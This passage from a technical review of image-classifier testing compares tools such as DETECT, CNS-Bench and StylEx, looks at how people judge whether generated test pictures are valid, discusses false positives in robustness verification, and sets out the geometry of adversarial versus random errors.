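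Chen and colleagues ran DETECT on 88 random faces for each classifier. The table counts influential edits, each of which apparently pairs one face with one channel. To exclude isolated cases, they selected only channels that were influential on more than one face.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Influential edits, selected / all | 415 / 548 | 168 / 524 |
| Channels, selected / all | 94 / 236 | 60 / 450 |
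| Selected edits, relevant / spurious | 329 / 86 | 55 / 113 |
| Selected channels, relevant / spurious | 68 / 36 | 39 / 56 |
| Share of channels relevant | 0.65 | 0.41 |

By this measure, two classifiers with almost the same accuracy rely on different attributes. The ResNet50's spurious attributes include frame style, eyebrow height and clothing. SWAG ViT responds more to face width, lighting and exposure. Chen and colleagues suggest that the unchanged main network could not adapt to the task.

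The selection keeps 76% of the ResNet50's influential edits but only 32% of SWAG ViT's, so the figure of 0.41 leaves out most of the edits that changed SWAG ViT's output. Most of those edits used channels that mattered for only one face, which makes them weak evidence of a systematic failure.

### Why the channel counts do not add up

The channel counts under the two labels add up to 104 for the ResNet50, although Chen and colleagues selected only 94 channels. For SWAG ViT, they add up to 95 instead of 60. The paper does not explain the excess, but the other counts suggest that a channel is counted under both labels if it added or removed glasses on some faces but not on others.

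Each unselected channel should account for exactly one influential edit, so the two counts should match. The ResNet50 has 142 unselected channels but only 133 unselected edits, and SWAG ViT has 390 channels but only 356 edits. This is impossible if the totals of 236 and 450 count each channel once. If the totals instead count a channel twice when it has both labels, subtracting 104 from 236 leaves 132 unselected channels for the ResNet50, and subtracting 95 from 450 leaves 355 for SWAG ViT, each one fewer than the number of unselected edits.

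This explanation conflicts with the stated majority vote, which would give each channel a single label. The vote may not have been applied in this table. If the explanation is right, 10 of the ResNet50's 94 channels and 35 of the SWAG ViT's 60 have both labels, and only 4 of the SWAG ViT's channels are consistently relevant.

The size of the gap between the classifiers depends on the rule for counting. Chen and colleagues formally define a feature as relevant if changing it alters the correct label of at least one picture. Applying that definition to the selected channels gives 68/94 (0.72) for the ResNet50 and 39/60 (0.65) for SWAG ViT, a gap of 0.07. Counting edits instead of channels gives 0.79 and 0.33, a gap of 0.46. The ResNet50 does better under both rules, but the published gap of 0.24 is not a stable measure of how much better it is.

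### Comparison with Mimicry, and repair

Mimicry, an earlier test generator, mixes the lists w of pictures from different classes and uses an optimiser to adjust the mixture until it produces a picture near a class boundary. Chen and colleagues compared it with a simplified DETECT that ignores relevance and looks for a change of label in every sensitive channel. The table shows averages over 50 random starts. Structural similarity compares the edited picture with the original, and a value of 1 means they match.

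| Task | Seconds, DETECT | Seconds, Mimicry | Similarity, DETECT | Similarity, Mimicry | Distance to boundary, DETECT | Distance to boundary, Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.3 | 96.8 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| Gender | 3.8 | 96.3 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 1.87 |
| Cars | 3.2 | 51.0 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Dog breeds | 3.7 | 12.3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

DETECT's times seem to exclude channel screening, which alone took more than five seconds in the earlier comparison. DETECT would still be faster on all four tasks with that time added. Its higher similarity is largely due to its design, because changing one channel leaves most of a picture unchanged. Mimicry got closer to the boundary for cars, and neither program was clearly better for dog breeds.

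Chen and colleagues also used the generated pictures to repair the ResNet50. They retrained only its last layer, on a mixture of 80% CelebA photographs and 20% generated pictures. Accuracy stayed at 0.997 on the CelebA test photographs and rose from 0.935 to 1.000 on generated pictures held back from the retraining.

The perfect score shows that the network learned to handle this generator's edits as the vision-language model labels them. It is weaker evidence that the underlying fault is gone, because the held-back pictures are a random fifth of the same collection and probably involve many of the same channels, and perhaps the same faces. It would be better to rerun DETECT on new faces and check whether the share of spurious channels had fallen, or to test the network on real photographs that vary in eyebrow height and frame style.

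### Why one step cannot reveal a dip

A glitch involves three inputs, but DETECT's first search compares only two points on each curve, the original face and the face after a step of 10. Suppose the raw output is 5 for the original, −1 after a step of 4 and 4.8 after a step of 10. The label becomes wrong and then correct again, but DETECT measures a drop of only 4% and discards the channel. If the output is instead 1 after a step of 10 and returns to 5 after a step of 12, DETECT records an influential channel but misses the recovery.

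Hill climbing starts only if the full step has changed the label, and it looks for just one boundary point, so it does not fill the gap. The label could change back just beyond that point, or it could change when the attribute is edited in the opposite direction, which DETECT never tries.

Adding the missing sweeps would take little time. The screening method that tries every channel classified 9,088 pictures in 139.5 seconds, or about 65 a second. At that rate, a sweep of 41 values would take about 0.6 seconds, and sweeps of all 548 influential edits of the ResNet50 about six minutes. DETECT now counts narrow dips, ordinary boundaries and gradual declines in the same way, and the sweeps would separate the dips from the other two.

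### More snow in six steps

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, change an attribute gradually. They use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step under the guidance of a text. For each object class and each kind of disturbance, they trained an adapter, a small set of numbers that modifies the model's weights:

new weights = original weights + scale × adapter.

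The adapter for snow on a jeep learns the difference between the texts "jeep" and "jeep in heavy snow", so increasing the adapter's scale should add more snow. To preserve the object's outline, Dünkel and colleagues apply the adapter only during the last 75% of the noise-removal steps.

They chose 100 ImageNet classes and 14 disturbances, six of them weather or dust and eight of them styles such as cartoon or tattoo. This required 1,400 adapters and about 2,000 hours of GPU time. They generated up to 50 pictures of each class, each at scales of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. A filter then removed pictures that no longer seemed to show the object, which left 32,028 sequences of six pictures. They tested more than 40 classifiers, and the table gives the accuracy of five, averaged over all disturbances.

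| Classifier | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| DINOv2-L with registers | 92% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 89% | 86% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% |

DINOv2 and CLIP lose the least accuracy, but the filter may have helped them. It selected pictures using features from a CLIP model and a DINOv2 model, so it may have removed pictures that such models are likely to misclassify.

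The averages rarely fall and then recover. CLIP's accuracy rises by one percentage point at low scales, which could be mostly rounding. A DINOv1 network's listed accuracy is 84% at the two highest scales, but its listed drop from the original accuracy shrinks from 7 points to 4 between them, so one of the entries must be wrong. These averages could still hide many individual dips.

Dünkel and colleagues record the failure point of each sequence, which is the lowest scale at which the classifier gives a wrong label. For snow, failures accumulate gradually. For the cartoon style, many classifiers fail abruptly at a scale of 1.5, perhaps because they switch to "comic book", which is also an ImageNet class. That label may be defensible for some pictures. The ranking of classifiers can also change with the scale. For the painting style, a standard vision transformer does better than the others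 at a low scale and worse at a high one.

The failure point ignores everything after the first error, so a jeep that is misclassified at a scale of 1.5 but recognised again at 2 has the same failure point as one that stays misclassified. Dünkel and colleagues report no such recoveries, but their data would show them. At a scale of 2.5, the ResNet-50 is wrong on about 9,000 of the 32,028 pictures. If 9,500 sequences had failed at some scale up to that point, about 500 of them must have recovered. Checking the six labels of each sequence in order would identify which ones.

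A recovery may not be the classifier's fault, because raising the scale does not always add snow. Dünkel and colleagues measured the strength of each disturbance with CLIP and found that raising the scale by 0.5 increased it in 73% of cases. The other 27% may include errors by CLIP, but a tester would still have to look at the pictures before attributing a recovery to the classifier. The adapters accept any scale, so the tester could also generate pictures at scales between those of the six to look for narrower dips.

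There is some evidence that the disturbances resemble real ones. After Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 partly on their generated pictures, its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, but fell from 80.2% to 78.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For weather, they compared generated pictures with a collection of real photographs. A network trained on that collection stayed around 95% accurate on the generated pictures up to a scale of 1.5, but was only 68.4% accurate on the real bad-weather photographs. They attribute at least part of the difference to other faults in the photographs, such as noise and low quality.

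### Training the generator with the classifier

A generator that learns only to make realistic pictures may leave out a detail the classifier depends on. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by researchers at Google, introduces StylEx, which includes the classifier in the generator's training. The generator receives the classifier's output for a real picture and has to redraw the picture so that the classifier gives the same output.

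StylEx then changes each style channel in both directions and selects the channels that most increase the classifier's raw output for a chosen class, averaged over many pictures. Adjusting at most ten of these channels changed the label of 83.2% of pictures for a classifier of perceived gender, 91.2% for one that detects diseased leaves and 100% for one that detects an eye disease in retinal scans. With a generator trained without the classifier, the results were 82.7%, 58.2% and 0%. In the last case, the generator produced only healthy retinas. A standard generator may therefore be adequate for faces but useless for subtle medical signs. A changed label is not necessarily an error, since adding signs of disease to a healthy leaf should change its label.

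In a user study, people watched animations of an edit on two pictures and had to pick out the same edit on another. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. When asked to name the most prominent change for the top attribute of a perceived-age classifier, they all mentioned glasses.

StylEx isn't designed to find glitches. It discards a channel as inconsistent if increasing and decreasing it both raise a class's average output. This rule makes sense for producing simple explanations, but the discarded pattern is a canyon, which a tester looking for glitches would want to examine.

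### Pixel training and coarse changes

In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) used a generator to compare coarse and fine changes. They altered many of the generator's internal values at once until a classifier gave a wrong label chosen in advance, while five people checked that the picture still showed the original object. Changes in the first six layers affect features such as shape and position, and changes in the last six affect edges and texture. Two of the four classifiers had been adversarially trained against small pixel changes. The table shows the average size of the change needed, relative to each internal value's normal variation.

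| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, trained against a small total change | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, trained against small changes in every pixel | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Adversarial training made the ResNet50 much harder to fool with fine changes, but coarse changes could now fool it at about a third of the size needed before. Dunn and colleagues suggest that these networks have learned to ignore fine texture and so depend more on coarse features, some of which are unreliable. Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that training a digit classifier against pixel changes made it worse at handling rotations and shifts. Dunn and colleagues did not find the same harm on handwritten digits, perhaps because coarse and fine features differ less in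 such small, simple images.

The experiment doesn't identify which coarse attribute caused a given error. In one case, the sky above a volcano darkened, lava erupted and rocks appeared in the foreground before the classifier predicted "goldfish". Since an optimiser chose the combination, these cases are closer to adversarial examples than to sweeps.

### When an edit changes several attributes

The same uncertainty applies to a single channel, though less obviously. If "eyebrow height" also darkens the glasses' frames, the classifier may be reacting to the frames. With a disentanglement score of 0.75, some of the 9,088 channels probably have such side effects, but the score is an average and doesn't show whether the few influential channels do. Chen and colleagues also trained their generators further on new pictures, which may have changed the score.

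Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that side effects are common. If the explanation for the excess in the channel counts is correct, more than half of the selected SWAG ViT channels added or removed glasses on some faces and left them in place on others. The team counts an edit as relevant if it clearly changes the glasses and only slightly changes something else. This rule avoids blaming the classifier for side effects that involve the glasses, provided the vision-language model detects them.

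The objection is less serious when an edit changes only features that should not affect whether the classifier detects glasses. If an edit raises the eyebrows and darkens the background, a large drop in the output still shows reliance on something irrelevant, though the channel may be misnamed. The objection is more serious if the edit makes the glasses thinner or fainter without removing them. The vision-language model would still detect the glasses, so DETECT would label the channel spurious, even though a lower score would be reasonable. This could be true of frame style, one of the ResNet50's main spurious attributes.

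Side effects can also cause a dip in the classifier's score. For example, increasing a channel named only for the eyebrows might also move a lock of hair across the glasses and then away, so the score would fall and then recover.

The StylEx user study does not show that each edit changes only one attribute, because people who agree on the most prominent change may overlook a smaller one that matters more to the classifier. In CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues deliberately combined some changes by training a separate adapter for each class, so that it would also capture the changes that normally accompany snow around that object. They acknowledge that they cannot always attribute a failure to the intended disturbance alone.

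A tester can check a suspected cause by isolating it. The tester could copy only the edited eyebrows into the original photograph to see whether the score still falls, then copy everything except the eyebrows to see whether the side effects alone lower it. The tester could also look for a second channel that raises the eyebrows but has different side effects. Leclerc and colleagues did something similar with their coffee mug when they kept the view fixed and changed only the drink. Chen and colleagues report no such check for eyebrow height, so their evidence that the ResNet50 reacts to irrelevant changes is much stronger than their evidence that it reacts to eyebrows.

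## Human judgement of the inputs a search finds

When an edit changes the label a classifier gives a picture, the classifier has failed only if the edited picture still belongs to the task and its original label is still right. Most searches assume both, because they start from a picture with a known label and make a limited change. But they also keep only the pictures whose predicted label differs from the known one. If an edit turns a picture of a 5 into a picture of a 6, a good classifier will label it 6, and the search will wrongly count that as a failure.

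### Five generators and 220 assessors

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people to judge images from five test generators. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A photograph of a car is therefore invalid for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still label it as an animal.

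Two of the generators change pixels directly. DeepXplore lightens or darkens the picture or covers parts of it, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Two others use generative models. Sinvad adds a random amount to one of the numbers the model makes a picture from, and Dunn and colleagues' Feature Perturbations changes many of the model's internal values. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, moves the points that control the lines and turns the result back into pixels.

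Each generator produced 100 misclassified pictures from handwritten 5s in MNIST and 100 from 5s in SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 from ImageNet pictures of pizza. Two people from a pool of 220 recruited on Mechanical Turk judged each picture. For digits, they chose one of the ten digits or answered that the picture did not show a digit. Riccio and Tonella discarded a picture if the two people disagreed about whether it was valid. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of the remaining pictures that were valid, and the second is the share of valid pictures that kept their original label.

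| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (pixels) | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz (pixels) | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad (generative model) | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations (generative model) | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus (line drawing) | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

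For digits, changed labels are a bigger problem than invalid pictures. Sinvad's house numbers looked convincing, but most no longer showed a 5. Multiplying the share of valid pictures by the share that kept their label gives only about 8% as real errors by the classifier. Riccio and Tonella had earlier found that apparent failures are more likely to be invalid when the tested classifier is good, presumably because a good classifier makes fewer real errors for the search to find.

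In the counts behind the table, the assessors agreed on 914 pictures and judged 95 of them (about 10%) invalid. They disagreed on another 166. A picture that one of two people doesn't recognise hardly meets the definition of valid, and counting all 166 as invalid would raise the share to 24%. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by letting people answer "Unsure" and reporting the share of those answers separately.

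The low figures for house numbers may partly reflect how hard the original pictures are to read. Faint noise should rarely turn a 5 into another digit, yet only half of DLFuzz's valid house numbers kept their label. SVHN pictures are small and blurry and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so people might misread some of the originals too. The surveys contained only generated pictures and a simple attention check, so they can't show how often this would happen. The pizza results are based on few pictures, and Sinvad's on only the ten on which the assessors agreed.

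Testers can get more valid images from a generative model by keeping its latent values, the numbers it turns into an image, close to their average. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted 11 of 25 altered digits (44%) as valid examples of their original class without this restriction, and 80% at its best setting. The restriction probably also makes unusual digits rarer, which testers may want most.

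### Programs in place of the assessors

Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs, DAIV and SelfOracle, designed to recognise invalid pictures automatically. Each uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it from those numbers. The network rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly, so the programs reject pictures whose rebuilt versions differ too much from the originals.

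The programs agreed with people on 78% of the pictures on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But a program that accepted every picture would have agreed with people 88% of the time, averaged in the same way, because people judged most of the pictures valid.

DAIV rejected DeepXplore's valid and invalid house numbers at almost the same rate (31 of 52 and 10 of 16). SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 house numbers from DeepJanus, although people could read 46 of them. It accepted all 65 invalid pictures from the other generators and tasks.

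Both programs measure whether a picture resembles the training data, not whether people can recognise it. Every MNIST digit has a black background, so the programs often reject a clear 5 on a grey one. ImageNet is so varied that they accepted every generated picture, including some that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts. General measures of picture quality have a similar weakness. *TestifAI* (2026) shows that an identifiable picture and an unidentifiable one can have the same score on a standard measure of realism.

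Neither program checks whether the original label is still right. DETECT uses a vision-language model for that.

### Counterexamples an expert would accept

A verifier can also report a failure that a person would excuse, because a robustness query doesn't consider whether the new label is reasonable.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They define an oracle O, representing a domain expert, that gives each picture x a set of acceptable labels O(x). For example, a digit that could be a 0 or a 6 has the set {0, 6}. A counterexample x′ is a true positive when the classifier's label N(x′) is outside O(x′) and a false positive when it is inside. The definition covers whether the label is acceptable but not whether the picture is valid, because it doesn't provide for a picture that shows no digit at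 all.

A human expert can't label thousands of counterexamples, so Afzal and colleagues used an ensemble of other classifiers instead. For MNIST, they used nine classifiers and accepted any label that got at least three votes. For CIFAR-10, they used 13 and required four votes. If no label had enough votes, they lowered the requirement.

Afzal and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three networks for each dataset. The ensemble labelled 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) as false positives. The paper reports rates of 6.9% and 1.95%, but those match only the first network in each table, at the smallest ε. They then checked all the counterexamples for those two networks by hand.

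| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples checked | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the ensemble | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, real errors | 13 | 4 |
| True positives according to the ensemble | 647 | 603 |
| Of these, labels a person would accept | 44 | 27 |
| False positives after the manual check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

(The paper gives 12.86% for the last MNIST figure, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

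The ensemble therefore missed more than half of the MNIST false positives. The 13 real errors that it marked as false alarms are more worrying, because at least three of its classifiers had made the same mistake as the tested network. When many networks share a failure, that is strong evidence that the failure is systematic, but an ensemble is especially likely to mark it as a false alarm. A tester who uses an ensemble to discard false alarms should have a person check the discarded inputs.

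Most false positives on digits probably come from originals that were already ambiguous. An ε of 0.03 lets each pixel change by about eight grey levels out of 255, which is too little to turn a clear 0 into a 6. In the paper's example of such a change, the original 0 already looks partly like a 6.

A false positive also doesn't mean that the network is reliable near that picture, because the verifier stops after finding one counterexample. Afzal and colleagues ran it again, set to ignore any label that the ensemble accepted for the original. On the first MNIST network, the number of pictures with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682. Just 22 of the new counterexamples were false positives, so the number of real errors rose from 616 to 660. For at least 44 pictures, then, the verifier had first returned an excusable or shared answer even though a worse error existed within the same distance.

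*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to discard excusable answers, by including the network's confidence in the property that the verifier checks. A tester can then ignore counterexamples where the network's confidence is below, say, 0.8. This removes many near-ties, but it depends on the network being unsure when a person would be.

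*From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) also describes a property in which the user lists the confusions to allow. In one example, a 7 may be classified as a 1, a 2 or a 9, but a 6 may not be classified as anything else. Such a list needs no ensemble, but it applies to every 7, including those that nobody would mistake for a 1.

### Changes that should alter the label

With a larger ε, the opposite error appears. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered 100 MNIST images so that people would see a different digit. Their program found the training image of another digit that was most similar to the original, after small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look more like it, as far as ε allowed. They also made some changes by hand. They counted a change as successful if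 more than 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit.

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the manual edits on 26%. At an ε of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the manual edits on 88%. A robustness violation at that distance may therefore be the correct response, because the image may now show a different digit.

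The team then tested a network with a proof that 87% of its test digits would keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4. The network agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by the program and only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was sound, but it proved the wrong property, since it required the network to keep calling a picture a 3 after it had become a 5. In a sweep, this failure would appear as a flat curve where the label should have changed.

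No simple limit on distance can prevent both errors. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always places pictures with the same correct label closer together than pictures with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Measuring what people tolerate

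In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured experimentally how much an image can change before people start to make more mistakes. They require a classifier to remain reliable over the same range.

They don't express the range in the transformation's own units, because the same setting can affect two pictures differently. Brightening a dark photograph may reveal a car, while brightening a pale one may hide it. Instead they use visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visible information survives. The visual change is

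Δ = 1 − VIF,

with Δ set to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture.

About 2,000 people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and answered whether they showed a car. For each of eight transformations, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and collected five answers per picture. They sorted the pairs by Δ, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find where accuracy fell below that for the originals. On ImageNet pictures, this happened at a Δ of 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for random colour changes. For blur it happened only at 0.98. The scale therefore doesn't measure difficulty in the same way for every transformation, and each one needs its own experiment. (For brightness, the paper's table gives 0.87 but its text gives 0.80.)

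A classifier meets the requirement if its accuracy on altered pictures within the range is at least as high as on the originals. A second version, which needs no correct labels, requires the classifier to keep the answers it gave on the originals. None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some came very close. With added noise, a ResNet50's accuracy on the car question fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. The largest drop was from 99.4% to 91.3%, for a CIFAR-10 network under changes of contrast.

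A tester can reasonably look for dips within this range. In a frost sweep, the tester would calculate Δ for each picture and treat any error where Δ is below 0.84 as the classifier's fault. The limit is approximate because it depends on the size of the experiment. With fewer human answers, the test detects only larger drops in human accuracy, so the tolerated range is wider.

The accuracy requirement can't detect a glitch, because it averages over many pictures and all levels of change. In a follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, the same team (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 kinds of corruption and found that no network matched people over the whole range. This comparison hides glitches even more thoroughly, because the team first smoothed the accuracy curves to make them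 monotone, which removes any recovery after a drop.

VIF also works only for changes such as noise, blur and brightness, and gives no usable limit for rotations or shifts. For those, a tester would have to measure people's accuracy directly at each angle or position. In the study of unusual poses, people with unlimited time recognised nearly all the rotated objects, which suggests that they would tolerate a very wide range of rotations.

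### A digit between 1 and 7

Suppose a tester starts with a clear 7 and gradually fades its top bar until only a 1 remains. Halfway through, half of people read the digit as a 7 and half as a 1, and the classifier labels it a 1.

Under Riccio and Tonella's procedure, the picture is valid because both assessors choose a digit, but whether it kept its label depends on who is asked. There is a one in four chance that both assessors say 7, in which case the classifier is wrong, and the same chance that both say 1, in which case it is right. Half the time they disagree. Two people are too few for a picture like this, and asking twenty would at least show that people read it differently.

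For a digit that could be read as a 1 or a 7, Afzal and colleagues would give the picture the set of acceptable labels {1, 7}, so the answer 1 is a false positive, while an 8 would be a real error. In one of their examples, the verifier first found a change to such a digit that switched a network's answer from 7 to 1. When they excluded both labels, it found a nearby picture that the network called an 8.

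By the standard of Hu and colleagues, the picture lies outside the tolerated range if this much fading usually makes people worse at recognising a 7. Any answer from the classifier is then acceptable, even 8. But if the digit was ambiguous from the start and the tester changed it by only a few grey levels, the change is well within the range. The answer 1 then counts as an error if the data set's label is 7, although Afzal and colleagues would excuse it.

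None of the three standards covers a glitch in this sweep. If the classifier labels the pictures 7, then 1, then 7 again as the bar fades, each label may be acceptable for its own picture. The sequence is still wrong, because the third picture looks less like a 7 than the second. A tester could show this by asking many people which digit they see in each picture. If the share who say 7 falls from 60% to 50% to 40%, the reversal comes from the classifier, not the digit.

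### Valid pictures that may never occur

People can agree completely on the label of a picture that no camera will ever produce. Riccio and Tonella therefore separate validity from realism, noting that a digitally altered dog may be easy to recognise and still look extremely unrealistic. In their study, DLFuzz, which adds noise chosen to cause errors, got the highest validity scores. They say such pictures are hard to find in the real world unless a camera malfunctions, so the pictures are more relevant to security than to ordinary use.

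Tramèr and colleagues make the same point in terms of probability. People can label some pictures that have probability zero under the distribution from which developers draw their training and test pictures. The oncologists' verdict on the breast-cancer glitch has the same limit, because no patient could have that record.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* also asks people to rate realism. This would remove cartoons and obvious fakes, but not a realistic image of a bus lying on its roof. Assessors can say that the image shows a bus and looks real, but a tester needs a traffic camera's recordings to learn how often it will record overturned buses.

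## How often the failures occur and whether they recur

A tester who keeps only the failures from a search learns little about how common they are. Suppose each pixel independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a glitch when swept. The chance that n pixels produce no glitches is 0.999ⁿ, so a tester who sweeps all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit will find at least one glitch in 54% of digits. For a small colour picture with 3,072 values, the figure is 95%. A search of 100 digits should turn up about 78 such pixels.

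The independence assumption, that one odd pixel makes no other pixel more likely to be odd, probably fails for real pictures. Vargas and Su found that a change that fools a network at one pixel often also fools it at a neighbouring pixel, and a picture close to a class boundary may have many odd pixels. Clustering leaves the average number of odd pixels unchanged but concentrates them in fewer pictures. If they always came in blocks of four, each digit would have 196 possible blocks, and only 18% of digits would contain any odd pixels, with at least four in each. A tester should therefore report how many pictures have an odd pixel as well as how many odd pixels the search found.

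### Why a found case needs a fresh test

Selection can also exaggerate an error rate. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A program that looks for groups of errors might return only the other 10%, and someone who saw that group might conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

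A tester can check whether a suspected failure recurs by using pictures that played no part in finding it. Suppose a tester finds a glitch at pixel 300 of one digit and sweeps the same pixel in 1,000 new digits. If pixel 300 is no more prone to glitches than other pixels, about one of the new digits should have a glitch there, and the chance of five or more is only 0.4%. Five glitches would therefore be good evidence that the failure recurs at this pixel. If none of the digits has a glitch, the rate is probably below 0.3%, because a higher rate would have a more than 95% chance of producing at least one.

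This works only if the tester chooses the pixel before looking at the new digits. If the tester checks all 784 pixels and picks those with five or more glitches, about three ordinary pixels will qualify by chance.

### Random changes can miss what an optimiser finds

A tester could avoid selecting for failures by changing pictures at random and counting the errors. This gives a fair estimate of how often random changes cause errors, but it can miss failures that an optimiser finds easily.

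In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues trained 45 networks, one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. They used gradients to find a small change to a picture that flipped its label. They then applied 2,000 random changes that were one, two, five or ten times as long, measuring length as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Even the longest random changes usually did not alter the label, although they could make an aeroplane hard for a person to make out.

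If the class boundary near a picture is flat, only the part of a change that points straight at the boundary helps to cross it. A random change is spread over all n input dimensions, so this part is typically about 1/√n of its length. For a CIFAR-10 picture, √n is about 55, so a random change ten times as long as the shortest successful one typically covers less than a fifth of the distance to the boundary.

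Sutton and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes whose members fill two balls of radius 1. The centres of the balls are 2ε apart, and the boundary is a flat surface halfway between them. If members are spread evenly through each ball, a random change of length up to δ causes an error with probability at most

(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

With n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, this is about one in 44,000. Yet by another of their theorems, all but about one in ten million members have an error within a distance of 0.2. Random testing would therefore make this classifier look very safe, even though an attacker could fool it by altering almost any picture.

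Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, had already argued that errors this close are what we should expect from a classifier that sometimes fails on noisy pictures. Let σ be the standard deviation of the random noise added to each pixel value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error lies at a distance of

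d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1%, this point is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. The noisy copies themselves typically lie 5.54 away in a CIFAR-10 picture, more than 20 times as far.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most pictures, the nearest error found by an optimiser was close to the predicted distance. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies were labelled "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the optimiser found one at 0.189. It also found an error with a different label at only 0.024, so the rate of one error under noise does not predict every nearby failure.

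They also tested noisy pictures as starting points. A theorem about the bell curve shows that the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most the same −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) for any classifier with error rate μ in noise, whatever the shape of its boundary. The five networks they tested were already close to this limit, so errors can move much further from noisy pictures only if the error rate in noise falls.

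The two papers report conflicting results on whether training on noisy pictures helps. Ford and colleagues found that it increased the average distance to the nearest error, though training on adversarial examples increased it more. Sutton and colleagues found that it gave little protection and greatly reduced accuracy. The two groups used different networks and training procedures, so both results may be right.

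A sweep of one pixel resembles a random change more than an optimised one, because the tester doesn't use the boundary to choose its direction. If a flat boundary is 0.23 away, a pixel value with typical influence would have to change by about 13 to reach it, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The label can therefore flip only if the pixel is unusually influential or the picture is unusually close to the boundary. This may be why Su and colleagues needed a search to find critical pixels in many pictures.

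Ordinary error rates in noise can account for nearby errors. A glitch in which the label changes and then changes back also requires a boundary that bends or breaks up within the range of the sweep, because a straight line crosses a flat boundary at most once.

### The space between single-feature tests

In 2010, the statisticians Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni used geometry to show how much one-at-a-time tests leave out. If each of k features ranges from −1 to 1, their combinations form a k-dimensional cube. When a tester starts at the centre and changes only one feature at a time, every test lies within a distance of 1 from the centre, inside the largest ball that fits in the cube.

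In two dimensions, this ball is a circle that fills 79% of the square. In three dimensions, it fills 52% of the cube. In ten dimensions, the ball has a volume of π⁵/120, or about 2.55, and the cube has a volume of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the ball fills only 0.25% of the cube. Even that percentage overstates what ten sweeps through the centre cover, because the sweeps are lines and have no volume.

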